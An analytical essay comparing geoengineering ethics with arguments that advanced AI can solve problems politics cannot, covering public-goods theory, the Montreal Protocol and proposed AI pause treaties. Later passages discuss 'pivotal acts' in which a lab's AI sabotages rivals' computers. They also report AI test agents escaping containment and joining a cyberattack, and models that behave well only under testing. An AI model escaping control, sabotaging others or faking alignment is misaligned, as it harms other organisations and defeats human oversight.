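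Horton and Keith also assumed that the self-interested country would be trying to improve the climate. McLaren, in *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, complains that most modelling assumes this too, and adds a benign planner who looks after the whole globe. A country might instead use geoengineering to justify selling more oil or to gain a military advantage. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, has already released sulphur dioxide to sell "cooling credits", which allow buyers to go on emitting. The poor can expect much less benefit as a by-product if powerful countries want something other than a cooler planet.

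Hourdequin's larger concern was that the poor would have no say in the decision, and benefits that reach them as a by-product do not give them one. She cites interviews that Wylie Carr and Christopher Preston held with people from the South Pacific, the North American Arctic and sub-Saharan Africa. Many did not reject geoengineering research outright but feared that it would further weaken their peoples' control over their own future. People could reasonably object to that loss of control even if someone else's decision made their country cooler and better fed.

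Clark thinks the most successful objection is that rich countries, if they act only in their own interests, would have little reason to keep cutting emissions once geoengineering had removed the damage they can see. Some American politicians have already concluded that geoengineering could take the place of those cuts. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, praised it for promising to deal with global warming "for just a few billion dollars a year". Even if Horton and Keith are consistent about why countries would use the technology, they may be too hopeful about what those countries would do next.

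### Clark's two tests

Clark's main argument is that both sides keep making assumptions about political actors' behavior that aren't even roughly accurate, or changing those assumptions partway through an argument without good reason. She distinguishes full compliance, the assumption that everyone will from now on do what they ought to do about the energy transition, from partial compliance, the assumption that some powerful actors will keep failing to do so.

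An argument can be consistent and still fail the test of accuracy. In a 2021 newspaper article, Keith supported geoengineering research even if the world eliminated its emissions by 2050, because the heat waves and storms would continue. The asymmetry charge doesn't apply to this argument, which isn't pessimistic about politics. Clark accepts that such reasoning is useful for setting a goal and for seeing who is to blame for missing it. But the policies in force when she wrote were projected to lead to 2.7 °C of warming by the end of the century. A technology that would be worth researching if everyone behaved well may not be worth researching otherwise.

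Her example of inconsistency among critics is the proposal for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which more than 60 scholars launched on 17 January 2022 and more than 600 have since supported. Governments that signed would promise not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, deploy it or support it in international bodies. Biermann and colleagues argued for the agreement by writing that "the current world order seems unfit" to reach agreements on fair and effective control of geoengineering. Yet they also wrote that decarbonisation "is feasible if the right steps are taken". Clark asks why a world order that can't agree on how to control geoengineering should be able to decarbonise at anything like the speed required.

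Their article contains part of an answer, which Clark does not discuss. They think fair control of geoengineering would require every country to take part, the most vulnerable countries to have vetoes, and a new body to enforce the decisions, whereas a country can close a coal plant without any of that. The non-use agreement could also start with a few willing governments, and the bans on mining in Antarctica and on ozone-destroying chemicals are precedents for it. So the tasks do differ in what they require politically.

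But they also come partly from an uneven standard. Biermann and colleagues ask whether the world could govern geoengineering fairly, with a say for everyone, but only whether it could decarbonise at all. Decarbonisation would look just as hopeless if it had to give the poorest countries vetoes over the richest. They also warn that a few countries could geoengineer on their own, but the agreement would bind only the countries that signed it. They reply that wide opposition would cut off funding and support elsewhere, which may be true of universities and foundations but is harder to believe of a determined state.

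Critics could also defend their position by arguing that geoengineering itself changes how people behave. Governments might be open to persuasion now, but lose interest in cutting emissions once the technology hides the damage from voters. Clark finds this plausible but unproven. She cites research suggesting that people who hear of such a drastic remedy become more committed to reducing emissions, and adds that fewer disasters would leave more money and labour for doing so. Freiman notes that countries with little to fear from warming might cut emissions to avoid the risk of someone else geoengineering alone. Because the effect could plausibly go either way, Clark concludes that anyone especially pessimistic or optimistic about how a technology will affect politics must justify that view.

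### What to assume about the powerful

Both sides could be consistent while settling on any assumption they liked, so Clark proposes a specific one. She begins with an example in which ten people need to build a dam before a flood, but five of them will not help. If the five just drink coffee, the others should work harder and finish the dam. If the five steal the materials at night, the others may do better to give up and protect themselves. One therefore has to predict not only that some people will fail to do their part, but also what they will do instead.

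Clark disputes the accuracy of the philosopher Mark Budolfson's rule that nations act only in the interests of their current citizens, because leaders are often corrupt and a state may have no single interest. She instead assumes "non-compliance of the powerful", which means that the actors with most influence over policy will keep pursuing what they see as their interests, though they may be mistaken about those interests or change their minds. These actors include companies and lobby groups as well as politicians. She cites Martin Gilens's finding that policies with majority support in the United States usually fail when the economic elite doesn't support them.

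She says she has only sketched this view. It doesn't yet predict much, because almost anything a company does could advance what the company believes to be its interests. The view becomes useful once someone identifies the actors and finds out what they want.

On this assumption, Clark thinks the choice is roughly between two bad futures. If scientists give up the research, fossil-fuel interests still delay the energy transition, warming goes well beyond 1.5 °C and nobody has a quick way to reduce the harm. If the research goes ahead, the transition is slower still, rich countries set the temperature to suit their own economies, and the risks of conflict and termination shock increase, but later governments may be able to relieve some of the suffering. Clark does not say which is better. She argues that critics need to show more than that geoengineering would slow emission cuts, because it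 could still be worth having.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that warming would reach 2.7 °C without geoengineering. With it, slower emissions cuts add 0.5 °C and the particles remove 1 °C, leaving 2.2 °C. If the programme collapses, warming rises to 3.2 °C. Judged by expected warming alone, geoengineering is the better choice if the chance of collapse is below 50%. The true limit would be lower, because sudden warming does more damage than the same warming spread over decades. If slower cuts added more than 1 °C, geoengineering would increase warming even without a collapse.

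Clark warns that her assumption is for people who are trying to do the right thing and must plan around others who are not. The head of an oil company cannot use it to decide what to do, because she is one of the people who make it true. Clark cites a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, under which an argument for a policy is incomplete if it fails when certain people make it. She tells her readers, whom she describes as well educated and relatively powerful, to be wary of the same mistake.

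The warning also applies to people in AI, in proportion to their influence. Schmidt may reasonably treat most of the world's shortfall on climate as given, but not the part his own investments add. The heads of AI laboratories are in a similar position when they cite the difficulty of agreeing on a slower pace, since any agreement would need their cooperation.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

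Clark's tests apply to the necessity argument with little change. Horton and Keith's reply also applies, since a country that builds AI-designed reactors to enrich its own industry would also reduce warming for everyone. So does the worry about slower emissions cuts, because a government that expects AI to solve climate change in fifteen years has an excuse to do less until then.

Cheap clean energy designed with AI would cut emissions, whereas particles in the stratosphere hide warming while carbon dioxide builds up. With geoengineering, every delay in cutting emissions adds to the warming the particles hide. Countries that relied on the new energy source would not risk a termination shock. But these advantages begin only once the source exists and people are using it. Until then, delay in cutting emissions does the same damage in both cases.

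The danger may begin earlier with AI than with geoengineering. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, suggested that scientists research geoengineering while observing a moratorium on testing and deploying it. Gardiner doubted that they could keep research separate from testing and deployment, because big projects tend to get finished once they have started. Still, scientists can model the stratosphere on a computer without cooling the planet. But building a very capable AI system may be dangerous before anyone uses it to solve a problem, if its developers lose control of it. Clark's assumption about the powerful also doesn't help to judge that danger, which depends on what the system does as well as on what its owners want.

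The largest difference is that geoengineering is one cheap and fairly well-known technique, while AI is an open-ended source of techniques. Philosophers can ask who would pay for the particles, who would want them and what those people would do afterwards, because they know roughly what the particles are. Nobody can answer such questions about "AI" in general. A by-product argument that works for a battery doesn't support a system for inspecting missile bases, because other people would have to accept that system, and for other reasons. Horton and Keith's argument also depends heavily on the low price of geoengineering. One rich state could pay for the spraying by itself, but every country that was to stop burning coal would have to adopt Hassabis's fusion plants.

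## The defence that technology asks less of politics

Supporters of the necessity argument can answer the asymmetry charge while still assuming that governments are selfish and slow. They can argue that the technical route requires less of governments. An inventor doesn't have to wait for nearly two hundred countries to agree, and a power company will buy a cheaper machine without a treaty requiring it to. If that is right, supporters have a reason to be more hopeful about AI than about politics.

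### How many countries have to act

Knowing how to make a vaccine is what economists call a public good. Everyone can benefit from it, including those who did not help to pay, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. Each country is therefore tempted to let somebody else pay. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the strength of this temptation depends on how the separate contributions combine. If *n* countries contribute *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and *X* is the amount that all of them get, there are three simple possibilities:

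- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), so only the largest contribution counts.
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), so only the smallest counts.
- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + … + *xₙ*, so every contribution counts equally.

Suppose five countries contribute 9, 2, 5, 1 and 3. The same contributions produce very different results, and so does the same defection:

| | Best shot | Weakest link | Summation |
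|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| The country giving 1 stops | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| The country giving 9 stops | 5 | 0 | 11 |

Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, because one good vaccine is enough even if every other laboratory fails. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because a single country where it still circulates can reinfect the rest. Cutting emissions is a summation problem, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

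The economist Scott Barrett, in a study of why countries undersupply such goods, argues that a project will probably be carried out if at least one country values it at more than its full cost. His example is the polio vaccine, which was worth more to the United States alone than it cost to develop. Suppose five countries value a discovery at 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1, or 22 in total. If it costs 8, the first country gains even if it pays for everything. If it costs 15, the discovery is still worth making, but no country will pay for it alone, so several have to share the cost, as European countries did for the physics laboratory CERN.

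AI could make many discoveries cheap enough that one country or company could solve problems that now need an agreement. This is a good reason to be more hopeful about an invention than about a treaty, and it doesn't depend on a flattering view of anyone.

But Hirshleifer's main result seems to point the other way. He found that people undersupply best-shot goods the most, summation goods less, and weakest-link goods the least. If my neighbour is going to make a bigger effort than I would, mine adds nothing and I may as well save it, whereas someone who slacks on a weakest-link task also reduces their own benefit. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play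 such games, taking turns to contribute, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction.

But AI laboratories are hardly waiting for one another to go first, because they can sell what their systems produce. The shortage is more likely to affect remedies that nobody can sell at a profit. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of the world's medical research money went to the diseases that make up nine-tenths of the burden on its poorest people. Cheaper research would help here too, but somebody would still have to decide to study those diseases.

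A larger difficulty is that a problem can change type once the invention exists. The United States had enough reason to develop a polio vaccine by itself, but eradicating polio requires action in every country where the virus survives. Inventing a fusion reactor would be a best-shot achievement, but the resulting fall in emissions would depend on how much each country built. Unlike eradication, that effort could still benefit everyone else if a few countries refused to take part, but so could a climate treaty. The technical route therefore has the advantage of needing fewer countries only until the reactor is invented. After that, its supporters have to show that countries that would not sign the treaty will want the reactor.

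### When self-interest changes sides

Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* summarises the usual argument that technology needs less political agreement. Climate negotiations divide up a burden, and each country tries to leave more of it to the others. If clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it and there will be no burden left to share.

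Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a ton of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, of which $5 falls on the country that emits it, and that avoiding the ton costs $40. The world would gain $60 from avoiding it, but a country that cares only about itself will refuse, because it would pay $40 to save $5. If an invention halves the cost to $20, a treaty becomes more attractive, but without one the country will still refuse. It will act alone only if the cost falls below $5. The defence therefore works only if inventions cost less than the old technology or very little more.

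Barrett adds the more hopeful possibility that some technologies become more attractive as other countries adopt them. Electric cars, for example, are more appealing when neighbouring countries have built chargers. Once enough countries have switched, the rest may follow without anyone enforcing an agreement. Agreements to cut emissions, by contrast, depend heavily on enforcement, and sovereign states are hard to punish.

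The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the obvious test of this defence. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and sprays. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The countries that signed the protocol agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and soon agreed to a complete ban. Within a decade production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

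People disagree about what made this possible. One popular account is that industry already had substitutes, in which case technology would have made the politics easy. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) traces this account to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the New York Times, among others. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought instead that the treaty had pushed industry into finding substitutes.

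Dugoua, an economist, tested the two accounts by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not rising. To rule out a general boom in chemistry, she compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. On this comparison, the treaty raised patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. Patents climbed gradually, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been holding back finished inventions until the treaty made them worth patenting, patents would have jumped at once.

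The molecules were old, and chemists had patented some of them in the 1930s, but companies still had to learn whether they were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to redesign equipment around them. Manufacturers began this work in the late 1970s and gave it up around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no sign of new regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes Richard Heckert, who later became chairman of the chemical company DuPont, as saying that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

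Some of the engineering did come earlier. C2ES (2015), an American climate think tank, points out that companies patented processes for making one family of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), in response to the 1974 warning, more than a decade before the treaty. But products that could replace CFCs in most refrigerators came only after regulation. According to the trade paper ACHR News, DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company introduced its first formulations in 1991.

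DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation for a decade, but in 1986, as its interests changed, it came out in favour of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it had commercial reasons as well as scientific ones. CFCs had become barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. Nobody would pay such prices while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market for substitutes. Its customers resisted less than they might have because the chemical was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator.

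This evidence supports the defence only in part. DuPont was willing to accept a ban because it had a plausible substitute in view, and a treaty that asked the world to give up refrigeration would have failed. But the substitutes cost more than CFCs, so they would never have spread on price alone. Governments had to make CFCs unavailable, and they also restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out of the treaty. Dugoua describes a ratchet, in which a modest but binding target forces companies to innovate, innovation lowers the expected cost of going further, and governments then agree to a stricter target. On that account, politics produced much of the technology that defenders would use in place of politics.

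A supporter can reply that in 1975 a good enough AI might have found a substitute cheaper than CFCs, and then nobody would have needed a treaty. That is possible, but only if such a chemical exists, which depends on chemistry.

The case is no more reassuring for those who would rely on treaties. Benedick recalled that the outcome was in doubt until the last minute, and that President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the agreement. Maxwell and Briscoe also warned against expecting the same success with climate change, where the costs fall heavily on particular industries rather than being spread thinly among users. The HFCs adopted to protect the ozone layer also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

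### Sixty years of technological fixes

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the defence its classic form in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, whereas a technical problem "involves many fewer individual decisions". For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to build an atomic bomb, organising the work was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore proposed looking for "technological fixes", which would either remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or make it easier to solve.

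His examples show what he meant by fewer decisions. A woman has to take a contraceptive pill every day, but she has to agree to an intrauterine device only once. Safer cars protect people who refuse to drive carefully. He even suggested that the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious leaders had, because it made war between great powers suicidal without making anybody kinder.

One of Weinberg's forecasts closely resembles Hassabis's hopes for fusion. Weinberg wrote that very cheap nuclear energy would make desalination affordable, and that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear desalting plants would be appearing on many of the world's dry coasts. There would then be less to fight over. He thought that if Israel had such a plant in reserve, its Arab neighbours would be much less determined to destroy its project to draw water from the Jordan.

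Nuclear power never became that cheap, and only a handful of places ever used it to desalinate water. Desalination did spread, mostly using energy from fossil fuels, but the region's wars continued. Weinberg also correctly expected electric vehicles, though they took half a century to catch on and owed little to cheap reactors. The hydrogen bomb is the hardest case to judge. No thermonuclear war has happened, but Weinberg called the resulting peace "terribly fragile", and one failure could do more harm than all the wars the bomb has prevented would have done.

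These forecasts are better evidence than the usual list of technical successes, because Weinberg made them before he knew how they would turn out. In hindsight, people tend to remember vaccines and forget the plants that nobody built, while on the political side they remember the failure of the Kyoto Protocol on emissions and may overlook treaties that work without making the news. A fair comparison would require listing problems in advance and then checking what, if anything, solved each one. One enthusiast's predictions are a very small sample, but they don't support the idea that technology reliably overcomes obstacles that stop politics.

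Weinberg did not believe that it did so unaided. He admitted that technological fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and he agreed with his critics that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action". He concluded only that technology gives reformers more options and more time. That is much too little to support the necessity argument, since other things can also give them time.

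The science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson tried to say in advance which fixes will work, in a 2008 article for Nature called *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, sets out their rules, which amount to these:

- The technology itself must do most of the work of turning the problem into the solution.
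- People must be able to tell whether it has worked by a measure that few of them dispute.
- The research should improve a standard technique that already exists.

Vaccination meets all the criteria. A dose protects the patient even in an American health system that the two men called notoriously dysfunctional, its success is easy to see, and researchers have been improving the technique for over two hundred years. Their contrasting example was teaching children to read. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports that they found no method that had stayed dominant, and no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century. A reading method depends on teachers, training and schools, so problems with any of these make it less effective.

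The rules give the defence a principled reason to be more hopeful about technology than about politics, because they explain why people who agree on little else may still adopt the same invention. In a passage Pielke quotes, Sarewitz and Nelson say a successful fix solves the problem while letting people keep the conflicting values and interests that block other solutions. Doctors, parents, insurers and school districts, for example, can all support vaccination without settling their other disagreements.

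But only some of the remedies that people hope AI will supply meet these rules. A better battery would probably meet all of them. A fusion reactor does badly on the last, since no commercial fusion plant exists for research to improve. A system for inspecting missile bases fails the first, because it does nothing unless governments let it in and act on what it finds. An AI mediator between hostile states has the same weakness. Sarewitz and Nelson say that where a remedy fails the rules, nobody should expect or advertise success in the short or medium term.

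Sarewitz later became warier of generalising even from vaccines, the best case. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, he called them "an exception, not an exemplar". He noted that the American government had paid for every phase of developing the COVID-19 vaccines, from the underlying science to manufacturing, and had guaranteed buyers. This took a lot of political action, which was possible because almost everyone wanted the result.

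### What AI's recent results add

The rule about improving an existing technique is a generalisation from research by humans, who have seldom produced breakthroughs on demand. AI may be changing that, and its results in late 2026 are the best evidence so far. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Researchers had been trying to prove this statement since the late 1970s. It implies that no practical number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the "permanent" of a large table of numbers, even though its formula looks almost the same as that of a quantity computers calculate easily. Seven weeks earlier, as Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI had published an AI-generated way to multiply very large whole numbers in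 slightly fewer steps than most experts had believed possible.

Results like these make it much harder to dismiss the first half of premise 3, that advanced AI can produce remedies. Someone who doubted in 2024 that AI would discover anything important should now reconsider. A supporter can also fairly say that the evidence about technology has changed faster than the evidence about politics, so some difference in optimism is to be expected.

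Mathematics, though, is an unusually favourable field. Both laboratories supplied versions of their VP ≠ VNP proofs that a computer program can check line by line, and once the program accepts a proof, it needs no licence, financing or local consent. A battery has to last through years of charging, and a drug has to pass trials in patients, before anyone can begin to adopt it. The proofs are therefore good evidence of AI's ability to solve well-defined intellectual problems, but they provide almost none about adoption.

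Adoption also matters more as AI improves. In the earlier invented example, where governments had a 0.15 chance of adopting the remedy, an AI that was certain to find one would raise the chance of success only from 0.12 to 0.15. Beyond that, further progress in research would help only if it produced remedies that people were more willing to adopt. More capable AI is also more dangerous if its developers lose control of it, so the progress that strengthens premise 3 can also mean that the benefits have to outweigh a greater risk.

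### Remedies that need nobody's consent

A supporter could avoid this difficulty by choosing remedies that nobody else has to adopt. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. One rich state could pay for solar geoengineering, which is why Horton and Keith could expect the poor to benefit from it without assuming any generosity. An AI system might in principle disable every nuclear missile on earth, whether or not their owners agreed. Pessimism about governments doesn't weaken the case for such plans, because they don't need other governments to act.

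But whoever owns a remedy of this kind can impose it. A plan to disarm the nuclear powers without their consent, for example, avoids the asymmetry charge only by giving its owner more power than any of them. The supporter must explain why other people will cooperate or, if the remedy doesn't need their cooperation, why one company or government should be trusted with it.

Some technical routes avoid this dilemma. People consent to a cheaper battery by buying it, for reasons unrelated to climate treaties, and nobody would object much to deflecting the asteroid. The dilemma is most serious when people have to change their behaviour but do not want to, as in an arms race. Political alternatives also look weakest in those cases, so the temptation to act alone will be greatest there.

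Writers on AI safety have argued about an extreme version, the "pivotal act", in which a laboratory usually builds the first safe AGI and uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by sabotaging their computers. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he thought the arguments for such plans were flawed and that even intending to carry one out does harm. A laboratory that means to shut down its competitors by force gives them good reason to fear it, which makes cooperation on safety harder long before any AGI exists. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, a few weeks later, he accepted that the world may need to change course but argued that many people and institutions should make that change together. He wrote that coordinating them takes more work but may involve less extreme risks than a single act.

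Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had popularised the idea of a pivotal act, defended the need for one in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, also in June 2022. He argued that one careful laboratory does not make the world safe, because a careless one can build a deadly system soon afterwards, so somebody has to do something drastic enough to prevent it. He also thought that an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to do this. That requirement strengthens the objection about safety, because a system that can overpower every rival laboratory could also overpower its own makers if they had misjudged it. They would have to trust it when, in Yudkowsky's own view, nobody knew how to make such a system safe.

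The best-shot rule is also dangerous because when any one actor can impose a remedy, the most confident actor decides for everyone, even if all the others have correctly judged it a bad idea. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories could each take a drastic action that would be disastrous, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring a second laboratory to agree would cut the chance to about 8%, but would bring back some of the coordination that the remedy was supposed to avoid.

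Yudkowsky himself soon turned to politics. In a March 2023 article for TIME, he called on governments to shut down large AI training runs worldwide and to make international agreements so that the work did not move elsewhere.

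## The opposite charge against advocates of a treaty or pause

A worldwide shutdown of the kind Yudkowsky called for would require rival governments to give up an advantage, admit foreign inspectors and keep their promises for many years. Critics can therefore turn the asymmetry charge around and say that advocates of a treaty or pause expect exceptional cooperation from states but expect engineers to fail to make advanced AI safe. This appears to reverse the position of Hassabis, who is hopeful about engineers and doubtful about governments. Like the original charge, this one fails if the people accused can give a good reason for being more hopeful about one group than the other.

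Stopping superintelligence would take exceptional cooperation because one developer who carries on can undo everybody else's restraint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. If a halt has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Cutting the yearly chance to 1% raises that to about 82%.

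### Lewis's three conditions

In August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses meant only to kill bacteria such as E. coli. The news still led to more calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. Lewis (2026) called these demands "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank.

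Lewis thinks an agreement needs three things. Governments must perceive a common threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must also agree that they need to act on it, but he finds China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. Although China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon, it seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. Finally, there must be few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder.

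He warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the Americans down. In talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Biological weapons are also hard to restrict without restricting much else. Earlier negotiators considered controls on breweries because brewing equipment can produce such weapons.

Lewis avoids the original asymmetry, since he doesn't expect AI to succeed where diplomats fail. But most of his case is a forecast based on what governments want now, and his own example of the missile crisis shows how quickly what they want can change. His point about breweries also applies less well to a ban on training powerful AI, because the training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. The condition about numbers is harder for advocates to meet, because a few countries can agree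 more easily than many and a halt on superintelligence has to cover everyone.

### The case that a pause would backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (September 2023) thought a worldwide pause highly unlikely, because each country would gain by refusing to sign or by cheating. She also thought that even a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the global institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

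Belrose expected campaigners to get, at best, a pause in some Western countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would then move abroad or work remotely for foreign laboratories, while safety researchers at home could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and if their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten. When the pause ended, companies could suddenly train much stronger systems and would have little time to find and correct their faults.

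Some of Belrose's readers defended a national pause as a stopgap until governments could agree on a global one. She replied that they weren't entitled to assume a global pause would follow, and asked whether the stopgap would be worse than nothing if it didn't. This is a fair question for any advocate who describes the treaty they want and then campaigns for something much smaller.

But she judged the alternative less strictly. She compared a badly run pause with a version of carrying on in which progress would stay gradual by default and alignment, the work of making AI behave as its makers intend, was already "doing pretty well". In support, she noted that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which parents can't do with a child's brain, and she thought training would almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely.

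Her forecasts have had mixed success. No worldwide pause followed, so she has been right about politics so far, and nobody has found out whether a pause would have backfired. Safety researchers also got models far stronger than GPT-4 to study. Her confidence about alignment looks less justified. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. She could reply that developers discover such faults by testing strong models, which is true, but in this case the testing harmed another company.

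Advocates have since dealt with her complaint that most proposals ignored hardware. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chip production and restricting research into better chips. These measures make her worry about tyranny more serious, because closing the loopholes takes more intrusive enforcement. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more.

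Belrose referred her readers to Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) for more on the danger of tyranny. Barnett was less pessimistic than Belrose about whether governments would act. He thought an indefinite pause was "somewhat plausible", and this worried him. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but other moratoriums have become permanent bans. The fear that a pause will never end needs a different answer from the claim that it will never begin.

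An advocate doesn't have to be very confident that a pause will last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that carrying on has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments agree on a pause and it holds, the chance falls to 2%, plus a 1% risk of tyranny. If the pause collapses, companies rush to catch up and the chance of catastrophe rises to 12%. Where *c* is the chance that the pause holds, agreeing to it is safer if

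0.03*c* + 0.12(1 − *c*) < 0.10,

that is, if *c* is above about 22%. With a 5% risk of tyranny, *c* would have to be above 40%. Belrose's objections therefore bear on the decision even for someone who is much more afraid of AI than she was.

### What the proposed agreement requires

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares set out their case for a halt in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would give effect to it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles, whose main demands are these:

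| Who | What they would have to do |
|---|---|
| The United States and China | Start the agreement, govern it by unanimous decision and each check the other's compliance |
| Other countries | Join later, and apply the same rules at home |
| AI developers | Train nothing new with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and get approval for any run above 10²² |
| Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Move them into monitored facilities |
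| Chip makers | Accept monitoring of their factories and sales, or close |
| Researchers | Stop work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier |

OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is more than ten times the limit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit, so the draft does not restrict smaller clusters. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build narrow ones for purposes such as medical diagnosis. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but would have to help ensure that it could not then build superintelligence. If sanctions and other measures failed to stop someone from building it, members could use cyberattacks or military force against the facilities responsible.

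A second version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, would have a council of fifteen countries make most decisions by majority vote. Countries outside the treaty could not own or operate AI chips that, unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. The version led by the United States and China comes closer to meeting Lewis's condition about numbers, because only two governments have to agree at the start. Scher and colleagues expect those two to bring in nearly all other countries by offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits and, if necessary, imposing economic sanctions.

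The advocates write that the political will for a treaty or pause does not yet exist, and that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. MIRI answers that a lack of political will is "often true of many policies right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding among policymakers could change it. Posner and Vermeule would call this a *deus ex machina* unless MIRI can explain how the change would happen.

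MIRI partly explains this by arguing that no government would benefit from a superintelligence that escaped its control, so a selfish government has a motive to stop one if it believes the danger is real. The two countries could begin by promising not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure. They could then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs and test ways of checking limits before accepting any. Abecassis, who co-wrote the report, adds historical examples of former enemies who formed defensive coalitions against an urgent threat to them all. Those enemies already agreed that the threat was urgent, which is Lewis's first condition. Lewis and MIRI have similar views of what an agreement would require, and differ mainly over whether it makes sense to work towards one before those conditions exist.

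### A special pessimism about superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares deny being pessimistic about technology in general. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they are much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and new drugs. They also say they worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios, and think better of human nature than many do. They call superintelligence "a special case" because other technologies do not think for themselves, plan to escape or build even more powerful technologies.

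They have reasons for pessimism beyond that list of differences. They argue that researchers will probably succeed in building AI far smarter than people, that present methods give researchers little control over what it will aim for, and that most of its possible aims would be bad for us. They compare a good outcome with a prediction that in two hundred years the world will contain exactly eight whales, all of them purple. This is so specific that it won't happen unless powerful forces are trying to bring it about, even though anyone can invent stories in which it does.

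People *are* trying to bring about a good outcome with AI, though, and training can produce results that would be very unlikely by chance. A commenter on Belrose's essay pointed out that nearly all possible settings of a neural network produce gibberish, yet ChatGPT writes grammatical sentences, because training searches for the settings that work. Another commenter replied that developers do not select for good aims as they do for ability. A model that has adopted its makers' values and one that merely behaves well during tests may get the same score. This dispute is about how training works, which researchers can investigate, and has little to do with anyone's general temperament.

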